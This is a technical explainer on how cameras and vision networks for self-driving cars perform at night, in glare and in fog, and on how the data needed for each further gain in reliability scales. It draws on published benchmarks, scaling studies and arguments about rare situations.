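The night score of 1.7 shows that skipping the processor can make detection much worse. Most readings in a wide-range night image lie at the bottom of the scale, where the detector could hardly use them. When Xu and colleagues applied a fixed brightness curve to the same data, the score rose to 50.8. The curve added no information, but it put the readings in a form the network could learn from. The raw images that Li and colleagues used already had such a curve applied, which probably explains why their scores did not collapse.

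With adaptation, raw data beat processed pictures in every row, but none of the three tests showed a larger gain in poor light than in good light. If image processors were discarding a lot of information at night, a larger gain in poor light would be more likely. (In one small exception, Xu's method gained 0.9 points in low light and 0.3 in normal conditions when Li and colleagues tried it on their own photographs.) A larger network can also improve detection more than raw input does. In Xu's daytime test, a detector about ten times the size scored 69.7 on processed pictures, while the small detector scored 58.7 on raw data.

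The night gains may be modest because rounding to the brightness levels of a processed picture loses almost nothing when each level is smaller than the noise. With a standard brightness curve, one level in the imaginary camera's picture corresponds to about 3 electrons on the dark road, where the noise is 5, and to 86 electrons near saturation, where the noise is 100. Rounding can lose more with a 120 dB sensor, which covers a millionfold range of brightness. Dividing that range into 256 equal-ratio steps makes each step more than 5%, so a 10% difference in brightness spans fewer than two steps. Raw data should therefore help most in scenes with extreme contrast, such as the low sun in Musk's example. Tesla's networks are far larger than the ones in these tests, so its gains could be quite different.

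### What processing can and cannot add

Information theory has a general rule about processing. Let X be the scene, Y the sensor's reading and Z anything a computer works out from Y alone. The data processing inequality then says:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I is the mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. No denoiser or neural network can get around this limit, however well trained. If two different scenes would produce identical readings, nothing calculated from those readings can tell the scenes apart.

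The rule applies only to what the computer derives from Y alone, and a car has other information, such as earlier frames. Averaging nine well-aligned frames triples the signal-to-noise ratio. At 30 frames a second that takes 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 60 mph travels 8 metres and a pedestrian may take a step. A second camera with the same view doubles the light, and it may avoid some of the glare if the glass in front of it is cleaner. A stored map can show where a traffic light should be, but not what colour it is.

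A network that has learned what pedestrians look like needs fewer clear pixels to recognise one, but that knowledge can mislead it when the evidence is weak. Suppose one patch of road in 1,000 contains a pedestrian, and a dark patch looks ten times more like a pedestrian than like empty tarmac. The probability that a pedestrian is there is still only about 1%. A denoiser that outputs the most likely picture would show an empty road, and in other cases it might draw an object that isn't there. The 1% probability would be more useful to the planner, because it may be reason enough to slow down.

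Learned denoising can still produce impressive pictures. Liu and colleagues simulated scenes at 0.1 and 0.25 lux, far darker than a lit street, and used trained networks to remove the noise and fill in the colours. The results were closer to the true scene when some of the sensor's pixels had no colour filter and so let in more light. The advantage was clearest in the darkest areas.

A better picture does not always improve detection. Xu and colleagues tested two large networks that convert raw data into pictures. Detectors using their output scored 33.6 and 37.5 at night, compared with 50.3 using the ordinary processor. Wang and colleagues found that two other conversion methods brightened dark regions but led the detector to mistake trees for traffic cones. Training the processing and the detector together, with correct detection as the goal, avoids some of these errors.

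### Event cameras

Each pixel in an event camera works independently and sends a signal, called an event, whenever the logarithm of its brightness changes by more than a set amount, so the camera has no exposure in the usual sense. *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles* gives event cameras a time resolution of 1 to 10 microseconds and a dynamic range of 120 to 140 dB, but notes that the pixels do not measure absolute brightness. *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) gives ordinary colour cameras a dynamic range of 60 to 70 dB, or 110 dB with special pixels. Newer car sensors have largely closed that gap, so the main advantages left to event cameras are speed and freedom from ordinary motion blur.

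*Low-latency automotive vision with event cameras* (Gehrig and Scaramuzza, 2024) combined an event camera with an ordinary camera running at 20 frames per second. One network processes each full image, and a second updates the detections as events arrive in the 50 milliseconds before the next image. The combined system responded as quickly as a camera running at 5,000 frames per second would, but produced about as much data as one running at 45. By the end of the 50 milliseconds, average precision had fallen by 10.8 points for a detector that used no events and assumed objects stayed still, and by 6.4 points for one that used no events but projected the objects' motion in a straight line. Average precision rose by 0.7 points over the same interval when the system used events.

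A faster ordinary camera can provide much of this gain. At 120 frames a second the loss was only 0.7 points, though such a camera produces more data and cannot expose a frame for longer than about 8 milliseconds. The time saved is also modest. A car at 60 mph travels 1.3 metres in 50 milliseconds, which could matter when a child runs out from behind a van but matters less for a pedestrian who has been standing in the dark for several seconds.

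*Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion* compared event and colour cameras on the same roads, using a beam splitter to give each half the light. In low light, the best event detector scored 27.2 and the colour detector 21.3. In overexposed frames, they were nearly equal, at 23.5 and 23.8. Over the whole test, combining their detections gave a score of 33.3, compared with 32.2 for events alone and 27.1 for colour alone. The event detector's advantage was largest for fast objects. Among medium-sized objects moving more than 20 pixels per frame, it found 39 to 60%, while the colour detector found 11 to 19%.

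The low-light result may overstate the event camera's advantage. In poor light, annotators marked objects on pictures reconstructed from events, so an object that left no trace in the event data probably went unmarked and could not count as a miss. The colour camera was also an industrial model, whereas a car might have an automotive sensor with a wide dynamic range. Events also become scarcer in the dark. The low-light frames had about a hundredth of the light of the well-lit ones and 38% as many events from real structure in the scene.

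Event cameras have a more basic weakness with slow changes, as Gehrig and Scaramuzza acknowledge, and a car on a collision course can produce them. A pedestrian standing 100 metres straight ahead stays in the same place in the image as the car approaches. At 60 mph, the sides of the figure move outwards by little more than a pixel per second in the imaginary camera. Vibration and moving legs will add some events, but an ordinary camera records the figure in every frame whether or not it moves.

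### Thermal and gated cameras

Thermal cameras detect the infrared radiation that objects give off because they are warm, usually at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres. They need no headlights, and oncoming ones barely affect them. A surface at 30 °C gives off about 23% more heat radiation than an equally emissive one at 15 °C, so a person can stand out clearly from a cool road, even in a black coat if some of the body's warmth reaches its surface. On a hot evening, when the road is as warm as the person, the contrast can disappear. A thermal camera also can't tell a red light from a green one. Glass blocks these wavelengths, so the camera must sit outside the windscreen, where it gets dirty. Resolution is also limited. With 640 pixels across a 50° view, a person half a metre wide is about 3 pixels wide at 100 metres, compared with 10 in the imaginary camera.

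A gated camera sends out a very short pulse of near-infrared laser light and opens its shutter only when reflections from a chosen range of distances are due back. Light takes about 333 nanoseconds to travel 50 metres and return, and 667 nanoseconds for 100 metres. If the shutter is open only between those times, the sensor misses nearly all the light that fog scatters back from the first 50 metres. Each opening also lets in very little sunlight, though adding up 1,000 pulses to get a usable image lets in 1,000 times as much.

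Fog still weakens the laser pulse on the way out and back, and a dark coat may still reflect little of it. Eye-safety rules limit how far a stronger laser could compensate. The camera can also estimate each object's distance by comparing images from several distance ranges, using the same timing principle as lidar.

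## How much worse do vision models perform in bad conditions, and does training help?

A network can fail in the dark because the camera recorded too little information, or because the image contains enough information but looks unlike its training images. More training can help only with the second kind of failure. A benchmark score doesn't separate the two, so the most useful experiments train the same network with and without bad-weather images and compare the results.

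### Night on real roads

*ACDC* (2021), a widely used test, contains 4,006 street images split about equally between fog, night, rain and snow, each paired with an image of the same scene in normal conditions. The network must label every pixel with a class such as road, person or car, a task called semantic segmentation. For each class, researchers divide the number of pixels that both the network and the annotator gave that label by the number that at least one of them did. The average over all classes, as a percentage, is the mean intersection over union (mIoU).

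In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025) trained a segmentation network called REIN on three sets of images from this collection. Software created the artificial bad weather in the second set by altering clear images.

| Training images | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only | 78.6 | 83.5 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 57.8 |
| Clear and artificial bad weather | 81.7 | 83.4 | 79.0 | 77.9 | 60.5 |
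| Clear and real bad weather | 78.8 | 85.5 | 82.4 | 82.5 | 62.1 |

The network loses 20.8 points at night when trained only on clear images, and 16.7 when trained on every condition. Real bad-weather images therefore closed about a fifth of the gap. Artificial bad-weather images gave over half of that improvement at night, with no real night images in the training set. Simple edits, such as changing the brightness curve, shifting colours and blurring, did as well at night (60.6) as the researchers' more elaborate combination of simulation and image generators.

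More training data would probably narrow the remaining 16.7-point gap. According to *ICM* (2026), the collection has only 1,600 training images, or about 400 for each condition. The comparison between columns is also rough, because the streets and objects differ. The fog scores are the highest in the table, and in a separate object-detection test the fog images scored 53.0 and the clear ones 32.3, even though fog doesn't make a road easier to see. Some of the night gap may also come from harder scenes. Comparing the score for each night image with the score for a daytime image of the same street would settle this.

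Scores on the whole benchmark have risen a lot. In a comparison in *LiDSeg* (2026), an early method, ADVENT, scores 32.7, while the best method that Shapiro and colleagues list scores 78.8. Part of the rise comes from larger networks, but *Ultra* (2026) reached 73.0 with an older network, HRDA, that had scored no more than 65 on the same list.

Scores at night have improved along with those in other conditions, but they are still the lowest. The fast networks in *LiDSeg*, from November 2026, score 54.9 to 56.0 at night, their worst condition. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) compares methods that let a network keep adjusting to new, unlabelled images while it is in use. The best method raised the night score from 40.3 to 45.5 and the fog score from 69.2 to 74.2, so the gap between them narrowed only from 28.9 to 28.7 points.

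### Few night frames, fewer pedestrians

The other common source of night results is nuScenes, a set of drives in Boston and Singapore recorded with six cameras, lidar and radar. *Selection, Not Fusion* (2026) counts 587 night frames among the 5,869 in its validation set, or 10%. If a network lost half its accuracy at night, its overall score could fall by only about 5%. Having so few night frames also makes comparisons between methods unreliable. In the paper's tests of distance estimation, the methods' ranking at night depended on the random seed used in training.

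*DarkDriving* (2026) reports night results for BEVDepth, a camera-only detector trained on the daytime part of nuScenes. Its average precision was 13.4, and it misplaced the objects it found by 0.79 metres on average. A different detector, which also used radar, scored 43.5. The paper gives no day score alongside these, so it's unclear how much of BEVDepth's poor performance was due to darkness.

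Dark images can make a system perform worse than it would without them. *UP-Fuse* (2026) took three systems that combine cameras and lidar, trained them on daytime scenes and tested them on 15 night scenes. All three scored 2.1 to 3.1 points lower than their lidar-only versions, because they had learned from the daytime scenes to rely on the camera.

Night tests may also leave out the people most at risk. Most pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, but *WorkIng* (2026), a set of recordings from motorway work zones, excludes pedestrians, buses and motorcycles from its night score because annotators had labelled too few of them.

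### Real glare and artificial glare

No camera can record the same instant with and without glare, so many researchers take a clear image and damage it with software. Aher did this for DRIVE-C, applying 12 faults at five strengths to ten 4.3-second clips to make 600 damaged clips. The clips have no object labels, so DRIVE-C can't yet be used to measure how much detection worsens. Aher tested a network that estimates the camera's health from the picture, and compared its estimates with health scores calculated from the fault's strength. The correlation was 0.34 overall, with 0.77 for underexposure and 0.73 for motion blur, but −0.16 for sensor noise, the fault that matters most in the dark.

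*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar faults affect vision-language models, which reply in words to written questions about images. The table gives the percentage of questions about nuScenes scenes that each model answered correctly.

| Model | Clear | Glare | Fog | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 (Nvidia, for driving) | 50.0 | 45.1 | 47.4 | 44.2 |
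| LLaVA-OneVision | 44.5 | 37.2 | 42.3 | 39.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 42.1 | 29.5 | 40.6 | 41.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 38.0 | 29.8 | 35.2 | 34.6 |
| DriveFusionQA (for driving) | 35.3 | 36.4 | 37.7 | 36.3 |

Glare harmed three of the five models more than any other condition did. Under glare, the gap between Qwen's confidence and its accuracy grew from 49.5 to 63.4 points, which suggests that its confidence stayed above 90% while it answered fewer than a third of the questions correctly. On a second set of questions, from the French driving-theory test, glare changed no model's accuracy by more than one point. This is weak evidence that the models can handle glare, because each question has only two to four possible answers, the models got only 45 to 56% right on clear images, and some questions can be answered from the traffic rules with little detail from the image.

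How far such losses apply to real glare depends on the formula behind the artificial version. Mammen and colleagues changed each pixel's brightness I, on a scale of 0 to 255, to:

I′ = clip(I + α · 255 · exp(−d² / 2r²), 0, 255)

Here d is the distance from a randomly chosen point in the image, r is between 150 and 300 pixels, and α is between 1 and 1.5. "Clip" sets any result above 255 to 255. The formula adds a soft white blob to a finished picture.

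Real glare adds photons before the camera takes the picture, and no software can remove the shot noise they bring. The formula adds a bright blob to a finished picture, with no extra noise. Two neighbouring pixels that differed by 10 brightness levels still differ by 10 afterwards, unless one of them has reached 255. A program that knew the blob's shape could therefore subtract it and recover the original picture almost everywhere.

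The blob also covers too small an area. At 3r from its centre, even the strongest version adds fewer than 5 levels. *Learning Latent Transmission and Glare Maps for Lens Veiling Glare Removal* (2025) shows that real veiling glare lowers contrast across the whole image, shifts the colours and adds to the lens blur. A real camera may also shorten its exposure when the sun comes into view, which darkens the road, whereas the artificial version keeps the original exposure.

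The formula is too harsh in other ways. At full strength it turns everything within 0.9r of the centre white, a disc up to 540 pixels across, where a sensor with a wide dynamic range might still have recorded a car. The disc's position is also random, so it may cover the object the question is about, whereas the real sun is usually above the road. A published score for robustness to glare can therefore be too high or too low, and it is hard to tell which without real images.

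Artificial faults are more useful for comparing networks. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tested many segmentation networks on artificial faults and on the real bad-weather images in ACDC, and found a high correlation between the average scores. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) found the same, along with positive correlations for individual faults that imitate night, snow or fog. A developer can therefore use artificial faults to choose the sturdier of two networks. But a high correlation doesn't mean the losses are the same size, and an average over many faults can hide a poor match for glare. This caution applies to *UniDA3D* (2026), whose night, haze and rain scores all come from altered nuScenes images.

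### Seventy-two perturbations on a real car

A more basic problem is that a network's errors on recorded images may not predict how the car drives. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) tested this with 72 artificial changes to sensor data, called perturbations. Of these, 41 altered the images for a camera-based driving system and 31 altered the lidar data for a separate system. The camera-based system was a small eight-layer network, based on a 2016 design called DAVE-2, that computes a steering angle from a picture of the road.

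The researchers began offline, with a 128-second recording of 3,840 images. They applied each perturbation at five strengths and compared the network's steering on the altered images with its steering on the originals. The average squared error was above 1.0 for only eight camera perturbations. But nearly all the camera perturbations caused at least one steering error of more than a sixth of a turn of the wheel, and 17 caused one of more than half a turn. These large errors can barely affect the average, because a single half-turn error among 3,840 images adds less than 0.003 to it.

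Next they ran the perturbations on the car's own computer. A camera that takes 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds per frame, and five camera perturbations took longer, so the researchers left them out of the road test. Among these were fog, rain and Poisson noise, which is the standard model of shot noise and the perturbation closest to what happens to a camera in the dark.

In the road test, a Volkswagen Passat steered itself at 20 km/h along a public street with bends, no lane markings and parked cars that partly blocked its lane. Software altered the live camera images before they reached the network. The researchers started at the highest strength, 5, and reduced it after each failure. With artificial sun glare, the car turned too little in a bend about halfway along the route at strengths 5, 4 and 3, but finished the route at strength 2. With darkened images it failed only at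 strength 5, and with motion blur it finished even at strength 5.

The offline results were a poor guide to some of the failures on the road. Raindrops had an average offline error of 0.80, but the car finished the route with them at full strength. Pixelation had an average error of only 0.10, but it made the car steer too sharply and fail 72% of the way along. Across all the camera tests, offline error had a correlation of 0.56 with the failure rate on the road, and none of the five combinations of perturbation and strength that were worst offline was among the five worst on the road. The correlation was weaker for the lidar system, at 0.40.

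The mismatch arises because a recording does not change in response to the network's mistakes. If the network steers slightly to the right in an offline test, the next image still comes from the middle of the lane. On the road, the next image comes from slightly further right, a view that was less common in training, and the network's next error may be larger. Even a small error can push the car well off course if it is always in the same direction. At 20 km/h, a car heading 2° off course drifts almost 0.6 metres sideways in three seconds, which is a lot in a lane with parked cars. A brief, large error in a bend can do the same.

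The researchers then fine-tuned the network on the original training images plus one randomly perturbed copy of each. They drove the original and fine-tuned versions three times each in every one of five real conditions: normal, a wet road, mud on the windscreen, low sun and raindrops on the glass. The fine-tuned network finished all 15 runs. The original finished all three runs in normal conditions and one of three on the wet road, but none of the nine with mud, low sun or raindrops. All three of its runs in low sun ended in a collision, two within the first 15% of the route. In normal conditions, fine-tuning also reduced the car's average distance from its intended path by 14%.

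This is good evidence that not every failure in low sun comes from missing information. Both versions used the same camera, and its images evidently contained enough information for the second network to steer. The perturbations didn't need to look realistic, since exposure to many kinds of damage was enough. Artificial glare can therefore be useful for training a robust network even if it is a poor way to measure robustness.

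The test was narrow, though. The network trained and drove on the same 450-metre street, at low speed. Following a street also depends on large shapes, which stay visible through more glare than a pedestrian 100 metres away does. Twelve successful runs in bad conditions are also too few to rule out a high failure rate. If the true rate were 22%, a car would still finish twelve in a row about one time in twenty.

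### Training on fog instead of removing it

Developers can train a detector on foggy images, or train it on clear images and use software to remove the fog before detection. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) compared these approaches in a driving simulator, which could render the same scene at several densities of fog. The table gives the average precision of YOLOv8, a common detector, which scored 69.2 on clear images.

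| Method | Light fog (visibility 165 m) | Moderate (100 m) | Dense (50 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clear images | 56.1 | 45.9 | 27.2 |
| Same detector, best fog removal | 62.7 | 55.9 | 43.8 |
| Trained on foggy images | 69.3 | 71.6 | 64.7 |

Training the detector on foggy images recovered nearly all of the lost performance, while removing the fog from the images recovered half or less. This fits the data processing inequality, since fog removal adds no information to an image and can remove some or emphasise the wrong things. One neural network produced images much closer to the fog-free originals than a simple rule from 2009 did, but the detector performed no better on them.

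The simulation had no pedestrians, and its fog is easier for a network to handle than real fog. It follows a standard formula that shrinks an object's contrast by a factor of exp(−βd) at distance d, where β grows with the density of the fog. In the dense fog, a difference of 100 brightness levels shrinks to 5 levels at 50 metres and to a quarter of a level at 100 metres. Rounding erases the quarter of a level, so no training could bring that object back. A network can learn to use the 5 levels because the formula adds no noise, but with a real camera it would have to pick them out of shot noise.

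Panwar and colleagues also asked whether a detector should train on one density of fog or several. They tested a lidar detector and one that combines lidar with cameras, so the result may not hold for cameras alone. Training on a mixture of densities gave better results in five of six comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.8 points. The exception was the combined detector in dense fog, which did best when trained only on dense fog.

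Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, studied the same question with cameras alone. Their software, Clear2Fog, estimates the distance to every point in a real photograph and adds fog to match. They applied it to 270,000 daytime images from Waymo's public dataset, using either a fixed visibility of 150 metres or a mixture from 50 to 300 metres. One detector trained on clear images scored 33.5 on clear images but only 26.4 in the 150-metre fog. Training on either kind of fog raised its score in the 150-metre fog to 31.9, but lowered its score on clear images to 30.8 with mixed fog and 29.3 with fixed fog.

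Training on mixed fog with three quarters of the images also worked about as well as training on fixed fog with all of them. In three of four comparisons the difference was not statistically significant, and in the fourth the larger fixed-fog set was ahead by 0.85 points. But each result comes from only three training runs, so the test could easily have missed a small difference.

Nearly all of the benefit vanished in real fog. On 1,140 real foggy images, the detector trained on clear weather scored 6.5, the one trained on fixed fog 6.3 and the one trained on mixed fog 5.9. A detector trained on roughly 800 of the real images, without any artificial fog, scored 25.5 on the real images held back for testing. Much of that gain probably came from adapting to a different camera and different roads rather than to the fog. Training on the foggy Waymo images first and then on the real ones raised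 the score to at most 26.1, and only after the researchers made the learning steps ten times larger than usual. Starting instead with KITTI, another public driving dataset, with mixed fog from Clear2Fog, raised the score to 27.2, though it varied by more than a point between training runs.

Volunteers judged Clear2Fog's images more realistic than those of an older method 93% of the time, but detectors learned about equally well from both.

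### Several faults at once

Most tests add one fault at a time, but a real car may face low sun, a dirty windscreen and a faded sign at once. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph in thousands of combinations of weather, light and obstruction. They averaged the confidence of five detectors and required at least 0.75 when the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, the distance it needs to stop on a dry road.

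With the sign's contrast, texture and colour altered, average confidence at that distance was 0.40 in clear daylight, 0.40 in the condition labelled severe sun glare, and 0.02 in thick fog with a low sun. The sun-glare result probably has little to do with glare, because the stated position of the sun is 10° below the horizon, which represents night elsewhere in the same study. The simulator also has simplified weather and no motion blur.

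Detection also failed in good light. In clear weather, detection confidence fell to almost zero at the stopping distance when a parked ambulance partly hid an ordinary stop sign. Vassilev and colleagues got the same result in a real test at 25 mph with a person standing in front of the sign. Such hazards belong to the long tail of rare situations, and better night vision would not help with them.

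### Small models and private results

The networks in these studies are smaller than those in commercial cars and were trained on far less data than Tesla's 2021 training set, which had billions of labelled objects. Mammen and colleagues chose Alpamayo partly because Nvidia designed it with production in mind, but they tested how well it answers questions, not how well it drives.

A commercial system probably performs better at night than any of these networks, but the gap between its day and night performance may not be smaller, because more data and a larger network also remove errors in daylight. Measuring the gap would require failure rates for the same system in daylight, darkness and low sun, which companies rarely publish.

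## Does each further gain in reliability cost more than the last?

Separate failure rates for daylight, darkness and low sun matter because a car's overall failure rate is a weighted sum of them:

total failure rate = sum over all conditions of (share of driving × failure rate in that condition)

Suppose a system fails once per million miles in 98% of its driving and once per 10,000 miles in the other 2%, perhaps in low sun or on unlit roads. Over 100 million miles, it fails 98 times in the easy conditions and 200 times in the hard ones. A tenfold improvement in the easy conditions would prevent 88 of those 298 failures, or about 30%. The same improvement in the hard conditions would prevent 180, or about 60%.

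This is the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law in computing, where speeding up one part of a program can't save more time than that part takes. It also applies when failures are split more evenly. About half of fatal crashes with human drivers happen in the dark, so a car whose fatal crashes were split the same way would eliminate only about half of them by becoming perfect in daylight.

A developer who keeps working on the easy conditions will therefore get less and less improvement for the same money. The developer could switch to the hard conditions, and the arithmetic alone doesn't make reliability more expensive to improve there. It would be more expensive if extra training data brought smaller and smaller gains, if the important events were too rare to collect, or if the camera had never recorded the needed information.

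### How much data another nine takes

When researchers train the same kind of network on larger and larger datasets, the error often follows a curve of this form:

error = A·N^(−a) + E

N is the number of training examples, and A and a are constants that researchers fit to their results. The first term is the reducible error, which shrinks as N grows, and E is the error floor.

Halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/a) times as much data. Cutting it tenfold, which adds a nine, takes 10^(1/a) times as much.

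| Exponent a | Data needed to halve the reducible error | Data needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 2,150 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 1.0 | 2 times | 10 times |

A small change in the exponent a greatly changes how much data each added nine of reliability requires, so a useful forecast depends on an accurate estimate of a. Developers can also lower A without collecting more data, by using a better network or cleaner labels, but neither lowers the error floor. If the floor makes up 5% of a system's present errors, even unlimited data can't cut total errors more than twentyfold.

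### What the published curves measure

Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published study of how driving software improves with scale. The researchers trained 84 networks to predict where road users will go next, using a collection of 447,000 hours of human driving. As they increased computing, network size and data together, the error fell roughly as a power law, the first term of the formula above with computing in place of N. But the curve bent, and the formula fit much better with a constant added.

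That constant may not be a true floor. Some of it may be real unpredictability, since nobody can be sure whether a pedestrian at the kerb will step out. Baniodeh and colleagues think the more likely causes are a dataset that was too small, training examples that overlapped too much, and scene descriptions that were too crude. They also fine-tuned the networks to drive in simulation, where the number of failures fell in a similar way. Those failures included making much more or much less progress than the human driver, so the result is weak evidence about crashes.

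None of this covers cameras, because the networks received a list of positions, speeds, road lines and traffic lights that other software had already worked out. If the camera missed a pedestrian, that person was not on the list.

A year later, in Waymo's first scaling study of perception, *STELLAR*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to detect objects in three dimensions from lidar, radar and cameras together, with up to 51.2 million examples. More data always lowered the error, but the curves flattened sooner than those for language models usually do. The researchers attribute this to repetitive driving data and imperfect labels. Another network had produced most of the labels, and they trained only on objects it had marked with reasonable confidence, so the new networks could not learn from objects it missed. Better labels could lower this kind of error floor, but not one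 set by the camera.

The closest published match to a camera-only system is an Nvidia-led study, *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained networks to turn images from three cameras directly into a driving path, using between 16 and 8,192 hours of recordings. A later paper, *DriveVLA-W0* (2025), describes the gains as roughly log-linear, meaning that each doubling of the data brought a similar improvement.

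About 84% of the recordings came from daytime, 9% from night and 7% from twilight. The researchers kept this mix the same at every dataset size, so the largest dataset had about 740 hours of night driving and the smallest about an hour and a half. They compared the curves for lane keeping, lane changes and turns, but not for day and night, which would have directly tested whether darkness has a higher floor. Even that test could have been confounded by image size, because the images had been shrunk to 734 pixels wide. If each camera covered 120°, a pedestrian 100 metres away would have been about one pixel wide, and the network could have hit a floor caused by the low resolution rather than the dark.

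Plateaus also appear at very different dataset sizes. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), a network that learned to drive by imitation in a simulator had nearly stopped improving after about 20,000 scenes, while Waymo's networks were still improving with tens of millions of recordings. The tasks and scores differ, but this suggests that an early plateau can reflect the network or the simulator more than the difficulty of driving.

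### Rare situations

Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues that the number of different dangerous situations matters as much as how often they occur. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), he compared two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles. One car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing would reveal each kind about ten times, so engineers would have a good chance of fixing them all. The other car faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. The same testing would reveal about 1% of them, and fixing those would raise the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

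In principle, more driving would still work. If one encounter is enough to fix a problem, the second car needs about 230 billion miles to deal with 90% of the kinds, and another 230 billion to deal with 90% of the rest. Every nine costs the same, but it costs far more than a test fleet can drive. (Americans together drive 230 billion miles in about 25 days.)

Real surprises presumably range from fairly common to almost unique. If each group of situations ten times rarer than the last causes half as many failures in total, then ten times as much driving covers one more group and halves the remaining failures. This is the scaling curve with an exponent of about 0.3. If the rarer groups cause more failures than that, the exponent is smaller and each additional nine of reliability takes more driving.

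Encountering a problem may not be enough to fix it. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman cites a 2026 *Wired* article about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. The cause is unclear, but Koopman suspects that using a single large network makes bad behaviour harder to correct.

Many rare situations are also new combinations of ordinary things. In one of Koopman's examples, a person stands with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign around. Just ten conditions with five possible values each produce almost 10 million combinations. But a network doesn't need an example of every one. The network that Lambertenghi and colleagues fine-tuned on artificial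 image damage coped with real mud and low sun, which were not in its training data.

Combinations can also turn a solvable problem into an unsolvable one for a camera. With only headlights for light, the imaginary camera has a signal-to-noise ratio of 3.7 for a pedestrian at 100 metres. In the earlier example, haze from an oncoming headlight halved that ratio. If the pedestrian's clothing is also only 5% darker than the background, instead of 10%, the ratio halves again, to about 0.9. A network might cope with either problem alone, but with both, the noise hides the pedestrian.

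A camera in perfect working order can fail to record a pedestrian, and more training examples of that scene would not help. This failure doesn't fit Koopman's definition of an edge case, which is anything the training data under-represent, although Koopman argues that every mistake must involve an edge case unless the equipment is defective. The remote assistants Koopman recommends for strange situations would not help either. They interpret odd scenes better than software does, but they see the same image, and nothing would prompt the car to contact them if it hadn't detected anything.

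### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024) explain in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that rarity also makes learning less efficient. At each training step, a network adjusts its weights in a direction averaged over many examples. Suppose one example in a million shows a dangerous event and pushes the weights one unit in a useful direction, while every other example pushes them one unit at random. Among n examples, the useful pushes add up to n/1,000,000 and the random ones to about √n, so the useful total is larger only when n exceeds a trillion. If developers pick out the dangerous events first and train on those, they need to search only a few million examples.

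Liu and Feng prove a general version of this. If only a fraction p of the examples matters, averaging over all of them gives an estimate with at least 1/p times the variance of one that uses only the important examples. They describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity, but they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale, so an event ten times rarer makes the ratio only ten times larger.

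The proof assumes that the network learns nothing on average from ordinary examples, but that they disturb its training as much as the important ones do. These two assumptions rarely hold at the same time. Early in training, the network learns a lot from ordinary examples, including what a pedestrian looks like. Later it learns little from them, but it also makes few mistakes on them, so they disturb its training less. Liu and Feng acknowledge that real training will meet the conditions only approximately.

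More practically, they argue that safety-critical perception often has more than a million ordinary examples for each important one, while existing methods handle ratios below a thousand to one. A safer car also produces fewer dangerous events to learn from. But about a quarter of travel happens at night, so darkness itself isn't rare. A pedestrian in the car's path in the dark is rare, but a network can learn much of what it needs from the many pedestrians who stay on the pavement.

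The shape of the long tail is decisive for a developer who fixes faults one by one, as Koopman's two cars show. Liu and Feng consider it inessential, which is reasonable for the training problem. An earlier version of their article, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), includes a curve in which development cost climbs steeply as events become rarer. The curve is an illustration, not a record of what any company spent.

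### The march of nines

Karpathy, Tesla's former head of computer vision, gave the best-known estimate from inside a company, and it is more encouraging. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that in improving reliability, "every single nine is the same amount of work". He thought the team had gained two or three nines in his roughly five years at Tesla, but he was speaking from memory and didn't say whether the nines referred to trips, miles or something else.

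The same curve can show both constant work per nine and diminishing returns. In this example, each added nine takes the same amount of work but prevents fewer failures than the one before.

| Blocks of work | Failures per million miles | Failures prevented by the latest block | Miles between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 1,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 900 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 90 | 100,000 |
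| 3 | 1 | 9 | 1,000,000 |

Each block adds one nine of reliability, but the third prevents only a hundredth as many failures per million miles as the first, while adding a hundred times as many miles between failures. Someone counting injuries will see diminishing returns, whereas a company that can't remove the human driver until failures are a million miles apart will value the third block most.

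Karpathy's rule is also compatible with the scaling curve if data grow exponentially. With an exponent of 0.3, a developer whose data grow tenfold every year adds a nine of reliability about every 3.3 years. If the data only double each year, each nine takes about 11 years.

That growth can't continue for long. The largest dataset that Naumann and colleagues used covers about 250,000 miles. From there, gaining two more nines at an exponent of 0.3 would take about 1.2 trillion miles, a third of what Americans drive in a year. Gaining one more nine after that would take some 750 years of all American driving. Steady gains in reliability therefore need new methods as well as more miles. In *DriveVLA-W0*, for example, the network learns to predict future camera images as well as the car's path, which lets it learn more from each recording.

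Developers can also choose which miles to save. If one mile in 1,000 contains nearly everything a network still gets wrong, saving only those miles gives most of the benefit with a thousandth of the data. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), which used about 30,000 hours of driving, supports this. According to Baniodeh and colleagues, it showed significant gains from including more rare, or "long-tail", situations.

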